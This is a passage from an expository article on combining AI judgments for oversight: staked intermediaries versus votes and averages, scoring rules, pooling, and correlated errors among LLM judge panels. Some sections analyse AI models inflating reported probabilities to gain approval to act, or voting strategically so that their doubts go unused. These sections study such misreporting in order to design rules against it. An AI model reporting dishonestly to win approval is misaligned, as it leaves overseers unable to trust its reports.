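# Accountable Intermediaries and Open Aggregation for Combining AI Judgments

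## What makes an intermediary accountable?

Organisations that rely on AI models often put one question to several of them and then need a single answer. Each reply is a judgment, meaning a verdict or probability that one model or human overseer gives on a stated question. Open aggregation combines judgments by a published rule that nobody overrides, such as a majority vote or an average. An accountable intermediary is a party that chooses the combined answer and bears a loss if that answer is wrong. Bookmakers, for example, post odds on an uncertain event, take bets at those odds, and can lose their own money on the result. The choice between these two approaches matters for AI oversight because developers now use models to check other models' work and need a way to turn a panel's opinions into a decision.

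Suppose five models review a change to a company's software and give the probability that it is safe as 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. Someone must decide whether to ship it. Suppose the company gains 1 unit from shipping a safe change, loses 3 from shipping an unsafe one, and neither gains nor loses anything by holding the change back. Shipping has a positive expected value only when the probability of safety exceeds 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. If each model votes to ship when its own probability exceeds 0.75, the change ships by three votes to two. Averaging the five probabilities instead gives 0.70, which is below the threshold, so the change is held back.

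Two sensible rules, applied to the same judgments, give opposite decisions. The company could instead hand the five answers to an intermediary, who reads the reasoning and asks why one model gave 0.3. That model may have found a fault the others missed, or it may have misread the code. A vote or an average treats those two cases identically. An intermediary can tell them apart, but can also convince itself of the wrong explanation, and it may matter a good deal whether the intermediary faces any consequence for that mistake.

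### Contribution, discretion and loss

A vote and a bookmaker differ in who may contribute, who has discretion over the final answer, and who bears the loss if that answer is wrong. Other arrangements combine these three features differently.

On a betting exchange, traders buy and sell contracts with one another. A contract might, for example, be worth $1 if the change proves safe and nothing if it does not. A price of $0.30 then corresponds to a probability of about 30% (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). Traders have to wait for somebody to take the other side. An automated market maker is a program that removes this wait by always quoting a price and accepting any trade, and it moves the price by a formula. A supervisor is a model that reads other models' answers and writes the final one.

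| Arrangement | Who may contribute | Who has discretion over the answer | Who bears the loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The models on the panel | Nobody; the count decides | Nobody in the procedure |
| Average | The models on the panel | Nobody; the arithmetic decides | Nobody in the procedure |
| Betting exchange | Anyone who puts up money | Nobody; matched orders set the price | Traders on the losing side |
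| Automated market maker | Anyone who puts up money | Nobody; a formula sets the price | Losing traders, and the sponsor who funds the program |
| Bookmaker | Anyone whose bet the bookmaker accepts | The bookmaker | The bookmaker, or the bettors who lose to it |
| Unstaked AI supervisor | The models it reads | The supervisor | Nobody in the procedure |

If the five models vote to ship a change and it fails, the consequences fall on the company and its customers, who are outside the procedure.

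Only the bookmaker both chooses the answer and stands to lose money if it is wrong. However, *Optimal Online Bookmaking for Any Number of Outcomes* (2025) treats bookmaking as the problem of adjusting the odds so that the bookmaker profits whatever happens. A bookmaker who did this perfectly would have no financial stake in whether any given price was accurate.

AI systems often give an intermediary discretion without putting it at risk. In the forecasting system that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes, several AI agents research a question separately. A supervisor then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements, runs further searches and settles on a probability. A statistical correction adjusts that probability, and the supervisor has no stake in the result. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) call one of their models a "market maker", but it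 holds no money and, by the features in the table, is an unstaked supervisor. It states a probability, then revises it after reading an argument from another copy of itself, for up to ten rounds.

A party can also bear risk without having discretion. The sponsor of an automated market maker can lose money on a price that no person chose. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a framework for auditing AI services in which human auditors vote and no single auditor decides the outcome. An auditor who votes against the consensus may forfeit a deposit, and the chance of forfeiture is higher for auditors with worse records.

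*Evidence Markets* (2026) goes further by giving the final decision to a language model and the financial risk to those who challenge it. The model judges whether a piece of submitted evidence counts. Anyone who disagrees must stake money to challenge the decision, and the judge then reconsiders it in light of the challenger's argument. If the judge reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake. *Evidence Markets* acknowledges that the judge "remains a centralized point of failure".

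Who may contribute can matter more than how their forecasts are combined. Atanasov and colleagues used data from a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with human participants. Small crowds of proven forecasters beat crowds about three times their size, and that advantage was substantially larger than any difference between betting markets and averaged forecasts. A difference in accuracy between an open market and a hand-picked panel may therefore be due to how the panel was selected.

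### Proper scoring rules

Holding anyone to account for a probability requires some measure of how wrong it was, because a forecast of 0.7 is not simply right or wrong when the change turns out safe. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Under the standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a rule is proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

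The idea came out of weather forecasting. Glenn Brier proposed a quadratic rule in 1950 that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", according to the history in Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Write *p* for the reported probability that the change is safe, and *y* for the outcome, 1 if safe and 0 if not. The two commonest strictly proper rules are then:

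- Brier score: (*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score: −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened

Both are penalties, so lower is better, and a forecaster's reward is the penalty with its sign reversed. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the literature uses both signs. Some studies also sum the Brier penalty over both outcomes, which doubles it and gives a range of 0 to 2. Analysts report the mean over many questions.

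To see why honesty pays, take a model that believes the change is safe with probability *q* but reports *p*. With probability *q* its Brier penalty is (1 − *p*)², and with probability 1 − *q* it is *p*². The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it vanishes when *p* = *q*. The remainder, *q*(1 − *q*), is the model's own uncertainty, which no choice of report can reduce. If *q* = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. The squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the plain gap between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. The same model's expected penalty would then be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

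The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If the change proves unsafe, the 0.9 forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.81 and the 0.3 forecast gets 0.09. Their logarithmic penalties, using natural logarithms, are 2.30 and 0.36. The Brier penalty in this form never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty.

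All this assumes that the forecaster's only incentive is its score. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse what happens when the same report also earns permission to act, with oversight of AI agents as their leading case. Suppose the software company ships a change whenever a model reports at least 0.75, and approval is worth 0.01 Brier points to the model. If the model's actual estimate is 0.70, reporting 0.75 worsens its expected score by (0.75 − 0.70)² = 0.0025 but gains it 0.01 from approval, so it does better by inflating its report.

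Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a company choosing the best approval rule for itself creates this temptation, so long as the prize is small enough for perfect screening to be possible. They also show that the company can still approve exactly the changes it should by raising the bar to the report at which a borderline model's penalty for exaggerating equals the value of approval. In the example, that bar is 0.85, because (0.85 − 0.75)² = 0.01. Models with estimates below 0.75 would then lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval, while those with estimates between 0.75 and 0.85 dishonestly report 0.85. The theorem assumes rational agents, and the company must know how much its models value approval to set the bar.

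### Stakes and settlement

A stake is something of value that a party loses if its judgment turns out wrong. A Brier score on a leaderboard becomes a stake only when money, or influence over later answers, depends on it. Betting creates a stake directly, but profit is a rougher measure of accuracy than a proper score. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses Brier scores because an agent can raise its profits by betting heavily on near-certain events without forecasting any better. Among human traders, one large bet can largely determine earnings for a season, and Atanasov and colleagues found that rankings by earnings were less consistent from one season to the next than rankings by Brier score.

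Settlement is the step that decides which answer was right and so who gains or loses. The parties might agree in advance that the software change counts as unsafe if engineers have to reverse it within thirty days.

A settlement rule can also punish the wrong party. TRUST counts a vote as correct when it agrees with the consensus, which rewards voters for predicting how the others will vote. If the five models had voted on the software change under that rule, the two that opposed shipping would have been counted as wrong as soon as the votes came in. They could have lost their deposits even if the change later brought the system down.

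### The experiment nobody has run

The arguments for and against accountable intermediaries draw on separate lines of research. Economists study betting, mostly on human events such as elections and sport. Machine-learning researchers study ensembles, which use a rule to combine the outputs of several models, and AI safety researchers study oversight. No published experiment appears to have compared a vote with an intermediary that has something to lose, using the same AI judgments for both.

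*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing an accountable intermediary. Each model submits a prediction and a wager, and a formula gives more weight to predictions with larger wagers. On a set of medical exam questions, four models got 76.5% right when weighted equally and about 81% when weighted by wager. The predictions were identical in both conditions, so only the weights differed. But every model wagers, and no intermediary uses discretion in combining the predictions. A centrally trained combiner, with access to all the models' internal states and no wagers, reached 82.7%, so the gain may come more from learning which models to trust than from exposing them to loss.

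Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, came closer to testing the effect of the stake itself. Three models predicted whether six others would answer maths and logic questions correctly, with or without wagering fictional coins on their predictions. Accuracy was 81.5% with wagers and 79.1% without, a difference that could well be chance in a pilot with nine runs per condition (p = .089). The size of the wager was far more informative. Predictions with bets of 40,000 coins or more were right 99% of the time (168 of 170), against 74% for those with the smallest bets. Asking a model to bet seems to reveal how confident it is, whether or not the prospect of losing makes it more careful. Todasco did not combine the three models' predictions.

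Experiments with AI traders leave out the intermediary. Begin, Gho and colleagues (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, 2026) had ten copies of one model trade through an automated market maker on questions that invite common misconceptions. The market got 67.6% right, no better than a single copy working alone, which got 70.2%. Galanis (*Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, 2026) gave three AI traders separate private clues, and the median market put a probability of 0.91 on the correct outcome. That experiment tested whether prices can pool scattered information and did not compare the market with a vote. Gho and colleagues did give their market maker discretion, and compared it with the model's own first answer and with debate between models. On one test of moral judgment, it gained 10 percentage points on average for Qwen models and lost 1 for OpenAI's.

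Researchers comparing markets with averaged forecasts have usually used different forecasters for each. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average of several language models' forecasts had about twice the Brier score of a human prediction market. Having money at risk was only one of the traders' advantages, since they also chose their own questions, knew their subjects and reacted to one another's bets. Atanasov and colleagues used human forecasters for both methods and found markets and averaged forecasts statistically tied. However, the forecasters whose predictions were averaged also received accuracy scores, so the study did not test whether having something at stake improves forecasts.

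A direct test would combine the same judgments in different ways. Researchers could take five models' probabilities on several hundred software changes and combine them by vote, by average, through a supervisor with no stake, and through the same supervisor with a stake. After settlement, they could compare the decisions from all four methods and the Brier scores from all but the vote, which does not yield a probability. The difference between the supervisor's results with and without a stake would measure the effect of the stake, and the difference between the unstaked supervisor's results and the average's would measure the effect of discretion.

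## When do voting and averaging get the right answer?

A majority can be right far more often than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic explanation in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of Condorcet's jury theorem, which covers questions with two possible answers, one of them right. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under those conditions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right (if group sizes are odd, to rule out ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

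### Condorcet's arithmetic

Take nine independent voters who are each right 68% of the time. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(9, *k*) × 0.68^*k* × 0.32^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of nine. The majority is right when *k* is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. Those chances are 19.2%, 27.2%, 24.8%, 13.2% and 3.1%, so the majority is right about 87% of the time. With 25 such voters the figure is about 97%.

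By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when voters are worse than chance. If each of the nine is right only 32% of the time, the majority is right about 13% of the time. With 25 such voters, it is right about 3% of the time.

When a question has more than two possible answers, each voter can be less accurate. The answer with the most votes still tends to be right as long as each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. With *K* options and mistakes spread evenly among the wrong ones, this requires an accuracy above 1/*K*, as *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) notes for panels of language models. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove a similar result for one model that answers the same question many times. As the number of answers grows, the probability that the vote is right approaches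 1 if the right answer is the model's most likely one, and 0 if some wrong answer is more likely.

A model that does well on average can still favour the wrong answer on particular questions. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each of nine models is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 20% of the time on misleading ones. Each model is then right 68% of the time overall. Even if the models err independently on each kind of question, their majority is right 79% of the time. Adding more models cannot raise this above 80%, because a larger panel is more likely to get the misleading questions wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats as unrealistic Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Shared evidence that misleads one voter tends to mislead the rest, and these correlated errors can leave a large panel no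 more accurate than a few independent voters.

The 87% in the first example also averages over close votes and landslides. When voters are independent and equally accurate, and neither answer is likelier beforehand, opposing votes cancel and only the margin matters. A 5–4 majority is right 68% of the time, the same as a single voter, while a 9–0 majority is right 99.9% of the time. Some dissent is normal even on an excellent panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time have a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet there are at least two votes on each side about 61% of the time. A split panel therefore doesn't mean that the vote has failed, although a narrow margin is a good reason to trust it less.

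### Why an average beats its typical member

Averaging probabilities comes with a guarantee that needs neither competence nor independence. The Brier score's squared penalty is convex, meaning that its curve bends upward. The penalty halfway between two different forecasts is therefore smaller than the average of their two penalties. For *n* forecasts *p*ᵢ with mean *p̄*, and an outcome *y* of 1 or 0,

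(1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *y*)² = (*p̄* − *y*)² + (1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

The left side is the members' average penalty. The first term on the right is the penalty of the average forecast, and the last term measures how far the forecasts spread around their mean. Since that spread cannot be negative, the average forecast's penalty is never larger than the members' average penalty.

The five models that reviewed the software change gave forecasts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.70 and a spread of 0.044. If the change proves safe, the models' average penalty is 0.134 and the mean forecast's penalty is 0.090. If it proves unsafe, the penalties are 0.534 and 0.490.

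The average is not guaranteed to beat the best member. Suppose one model always puts 0.9 on the truth and four always put 0.5. The mean puts 0.58 on the truth and scores about 0.18, while the best model scores 0.01. An average can beat every member when their errors offset each other. If two models take turns, one putting 1.0 on the truth while the other puts 0.4, each scores 0.18 over time and their average scores 0.09. But the equation is not a reason to add disagreement for its own sake, since a wild forecast also raises the members' average error.

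### Pooling rules

The mean is one of several ways to pool forecasts. In the table, *w*ᵢ is the weight on model *i*, and the weights sum to 1. The odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The company ships when the pooled probability, *P*, exceeds 0.75.

| Rule | Formula | Five-model result | Decision |
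|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | *P* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ | 0.70 | Hold back |
| Median | *P* = the middle forecast, in order of size | 0.80 | Ship |
| Logarithmic pool | ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) | 0.73 | Hold back |
| Vote weighted by log-odds of accuracy | ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = Σ *v*ᵢ ln(*a*ᵢ/(1 − *a*ᵢ)) | 0.93 | Ship |

The first and third rows use equal weights of one fifth. For the logarithmic pool, the five odds multiply to 9 × 4 × 4 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 144. The fifth root of 144 is about 2.70, which as odds is a probability of 0.73. In the last row, *v*ᵢ is 1 if model *i* votes "safe" and −1 if it votes "unsafe", and *a*ᵢ is that model's accuracy. The result in that row assumes that each model votes "safe" when its probability is above 0.5, that each is right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that "safe" and "unsafe" were equally likely to begin with.

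These rules treat an outlier differently. If the most pessimistic model said 0.001 instead of 0.3, the mean would fall to 0.64 and the logarithmic pool to 0.45, while the median would stay at 0.80. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, sees the logarithmic pool's sensitivity as a strength, because a forecaster who all but rules something out has often seen decisive evidence. But that sensitivity also gives one badly mistaken model close to a veto. The logarithmic pool also has the property that, when everyone sees new evidence, the answer is the same whether each forecaster updates before pooling or someone updates the pooled forecast afterwards. The linear pool lacks that property, but its probability for an outcome depends only on the probabilities forecasters gave that outcome.

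Shapley and Grofman (1984) show in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that a weighted vote is the most accurate rule when voters err independently and the two answers start out equally likely. According to *Ranking of weighted majority rules*, Nitzan and Paroush had identified the weights by 1982. Each voter's weight is the log-odds of being right, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the voter's accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that the same weights follow from Bayes' rule for AI judges. A judge that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is right less often gets negative weight, so its vote counts towards the other answer. If all the voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority is the best rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this result to justify majority votes over repeated answers from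 one model.

Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the two more accurate members decide alone. With log-odds weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. Those two members decide the answer when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. On the software panel, a lone dissenter would need to be right about 97% of the time to outweigh four colleagues who are each right 70% of the time.

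The models' accuracies are hard to know. Someone has to estimate them from questions that have already been settled, or get weights from elsewhere, such as the size of each model's wager. The formula also double-counts evidence when models tend to make the same mistakes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that choosing the most accurate models gives the best panel of a given size if their errors are independent, but it may not if their errors are correlated.

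### Extremizing

Sometimes the correct combined forecast is more confident than any of the individual forecasts. Neyman imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will too. The correct combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because together they have then seen two heads. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3 in both cases.

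Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability away from a baseline, usually 0.5. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the software panel's mean of 0.70 becomes 0.78, and the change ships. If all five models had started at 0.5 and then seen completely separate evidence, the company should multiply their odds, which gives 144 to 1, or 99.3%. The right probability could therefore be near 0.7 or near 1, depending on how much of the models' evidence overlaps.

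But 0.5 is often the wrong starting point for extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) instead extremizes from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 0.5. Using the base rate can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose 90% of the company's changes are safe and all five models know it. A forecast of 0.7 then reflects evidence against safety, and if the models' evidence were separate, the combined probability of safety would be only about 2%. Pushing the mean up from 0.70 to 0.78 would move it in the wrong direction.

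Shared information can make even the plain average too extreme. In another example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts have no idea how often borrowers default, so each starts at 1/2. Each sees one loan record privately, and both see a third. The first expert has seen two defaults and says 3/4. The second has seen one default and one repayment and says 1/2. The shared record must be a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. The three records therefore contain two defaults and one repayment, and the correct forecast is 0.60. The average of the two forecasts is 0.625, which is further from 1/2.

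*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one model of how forecasters' information overlaps, that extremizing a combined forecast slightly (pushing it outward) is more likely to help than to hurt. The right amount ranges from a little when the forecasts come from close collaborators to a lot when they come from very different sources, according to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015). Language models that learned from much of the same text are probably more like close collaborators.

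### Fifteen language models against a human market

Igor Douven compared several pooling rules on AI forecasts in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, published in July 2026. Fifteen models answered yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. Ten were commercial cloud models, three each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one from DeepSeek. The other five were small models run locally. None of the fifteen could search the internet.

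The main set had 208 questions. Many resolved before some models' training data ended, so those models might have remembered the answers instead of forecasting them. Douven therefore assembled a clean set of 94 questions, 48 from the main set and 46 new, that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any model's training data. The table gives the Brier scores of four fixed rules. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of 1/*p*ᵢ.

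| Rule | Cloud models, 208 questions | Local models, 208 questions | Cloud models, 94 clean questions | Local models, 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.254 | 0.345 | 0.312 | 0.340 |
| Median | 0.275 | 0.368 | 0.343 | 0.354 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.287 | 0.399 | 0.360 | 0.378 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.378 | 0.368 |

Answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.250, which is better than every score in the table. On the clean questions, the mean of all 15 models' answers scored 0.313 and the median scored 0.343. The mean was on the right side of 0.5 only 51% of the time. The cloud models' lead shrank sharply on the clean questions, which suggests that much of it came from remembered outcomes.

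The logarithmic pool did worse than the mean in all four columns. Tests on human forecasts have usually found the opposite, according to Neyman. The logarithmic pool probably did worse here because it gives more influence to confident forecasts, and these models were often confidently wrong.

Douven also trained two programs to combine the forecasts, using the 160 older questions. Logistic regression, which here learns one weight per model, scored 0.241 on the clean questions, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both beat every individual model, but only the regression beat a constant forecast of 0.5, and not by much. It did better than the mean on just 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a few large wins. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The regression picked out more true statements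 than the mean did, so it had learned something, but part of its gain may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

The human market's closing prices on the 208 questions scored 0.098, against 0.266 for the mean of all the models. Closing prices reflect news that the models never saw, so Douven also used prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, and these scored 0.132. But about three-quarters of the questions had already resolved by then, so many of these prices were no longer forecasts. The comparison is fairer for the three OpenAI models, because their training data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had resolved. At that point the market scored 0.204 and the three models scored between 0.328 and 0.347, so the market's lead was smaller but still clear.

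Other human benchmarks are easier to match. In an earlier study that Douven discusses, the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from the pooled forecasts of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. The study did not compare the models with a market price.

### What open rules offer, and what they cost

Accuracy is only one reason to choose an open rule. If the company publishes the five forecasts and the formula, anyone can recompute the 0.70 and confirm that nobody has altered it. Participants don't need capital. An unweighted vote or average also works on questions that nobody could bet on because they may never be settled.

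No single party controls the result either, provided the company commits to a rule before the forecasts arrive. A manager who could choose between the mean and the median afterwards would in effect be choosing whether to ship. Even with an early commitment, a model could still exaggerate its forecast to change the result. The model that gave 0.7 could raise the mean to the 0.75 threshold on its own by reporting 0.95, but the median would stay at 0.80.

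Open rules also give voters little reason to investigate. One vote among nine decides the outcome only when the other eight split evenly, which happens about 16% of the time if each is right 68% of the time. If one voter guesses instead of investigating, the majority's accuracy falls from about 87% to 85%. Each voter may decide that the saved effort is worth this small loss, but if all nine guess, the majority is right only half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same concern about large groups of people, whose members may feel less responsible for the outcome and put in less effort.

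Voters may also have reason to misreport their views even when they all want the right answer. The Encyclopedia describes a nine-member jury that decides by majority. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty reasons that their vote matters only if the others are split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues must believe the defendant is innocent, so the juror votes to acquit. If everyone reasoned like this, the jury would acquit a defendant whom all nine thought guilty.

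The argument is weaker than it looks when jurors are equally reliable and the evidence is balanced, because the four votes on each side cancel and the juror should still follow their own evidence. The argument is stronger under a unanimity rule. Suppose a software change ships only if all nine models approve it, each model is right 68% of the time, and safe and unsafe changes are equally common. A model that doubts the change is safe can affect the outcome only when the other eight approve. If those eight voted honestly, the change is more than 99% likely to be safe despite the model's doubts, so the model approves it too. A unanimity rule is meant to give every model a veto, but it could discourage all of them from using it.

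This reasoning holds only if the other voters are honest, yet it gives each of them a reason not to be. Changing the voting rule can make honesty the best strategy again, and discussion before the vote can make strategic voting less likely. Voters may also value honesty for its own sake. In a large group, where a single vote almost never decides the outcome, even a slight preference for honesty can be enough to keep them honest.

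## How many independent opinions does a panel of AI models hold?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put 1,000 questions to nine language models with an average accuracy of about 68%. Their majority was right only 72% of the time, compared with the 87% that Condorcet's arithmetic gives for nine independent voters. The models tended to make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth.

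### The effective number of votes

Suppose each of *k* judges is wrong with probability ε, and let *e*ᵢ be 1 when judge *i* is wrong and 0 when it is right. The variance of each *e*ᵢ, which measures its spread around its average, is ε(1 − ε). Let φ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they are always wrong together. The covariance between any two judges' errors is then φε(1 − ε).

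The variance of the total number of errors is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, because each pair counts twice. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the panel's mean error:

Var(mean) = [ε(1 − ε)/*k*] × [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

For *n* independent judges, φ is 0 and the variance is ε(1 − ε)/*n*. The two panels are equally noisy when

*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

This *n* is the effective number of votes. Real pairs of judges have different correlations, so researchers use the average for φ.

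Kohli's nine judges had an average φ of 0.391. At that correlation, if each judge is wrong 32% of the time overall, a second judge is wrong about 59% of the time when the first is wrong. The nine judges are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

More judges of the same kind add very little. Five would give 1.95 effective votes, twenty would give 2.37 and a hundred would give 2.52. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *k* gives 1/(φ + (1 − φ)/*k*). The second term in the denominator approaches zero as *k* grows, so the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ, or 2.56. Li, Yu and Li (2026) in effect tested this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* by running 32 judges on the same three collections of questions that Kohli used, and measured between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

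### Nine judges against their best member

Kohli's panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The questions came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which every item has labels from 100 people. In two of its collections, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. Kohli counted the most common human label as the right answer. Kohli also used RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two AI responses.

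The last column of the table shows simulated results. Kohli measured each judge's error pattern on easy, medium and hard items, then drew the nine votes independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
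| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat the best single judge by 0.2 points on MNLI, which is within the noise, and lost to the best judge on the other three tests. Removing any one of six judges from the MNLI panel would have raised its accuracy.

Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those and wrong on 29. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 99.98% of the items they agreed on. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

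Some of these mistakes are debatable. All nine judges missed 51 items, though not always with the same wrong label, and 36 of those were in the third of the items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the human annotators. The models may sometimes have shared a defensible reading rather than a flaw. But ambiguity cannot fully explain why they erred together, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

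Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on these questions, roughly twice the models' figure. The estimate comes from drawing ten of each item's 100 labels. Those same 100 labels define the right answer, so the comparison favours people.

Weighting the judges differently recovered little of the loss. One method infers each judge's reliability from agreement among the judges, without using right answers. Another weights judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers. In every test, both methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but scored 2.5 points below a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers hardly changed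 the effective number of independent judges, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

### Stronger models share more mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a less redundant panel. They made ten judges by giving two different prompts to each of five small models that anyone can download. On 1,133 pairs of AI responses, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

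That panel was more independent than Kohli's, but its majority was right only 60% of the time on a subset of 400 pairs, counting ties as wrong. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes, yet their majority was right 93% of the time. A company would prefer the second panel, but it should not treat agreement among those three models as three separate confirmations, because they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

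Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers. Flawed answer keys may explain part of this, since two strong models that agree on an answer marked wrong are sometimes right.

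Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This figure needs careful interpretation because errors on the same question are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who both say 0.6 will have the same error whatever happens, even if they relied on different evidence.

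Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Copies of a single model are the most correlated, at up to 0.97 in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). But in Kohli's panel, two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, while models from different companies averaged 0.39. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

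Researchers disagree about the cause. Begin and colleagues point to preference optimisation, the stage of training that steers a model towards responses people prefer. In one model family, they found that the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 before that stage to 0.80 after it. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a different preference method, and the correlation between their judges fell by 0.02. Their training was very short, so this result is weak evidence against the explanation.

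### What the effective number leaves out

The formula describes the noise in a panel's mean error. It does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three judges face four equally common questions:

- On panel A, all three judges miss the first question, and each of the other questions is missed by a different single judge.
- On panel B, all three judges get the first question right, and a different pair of judges misses each of the others.

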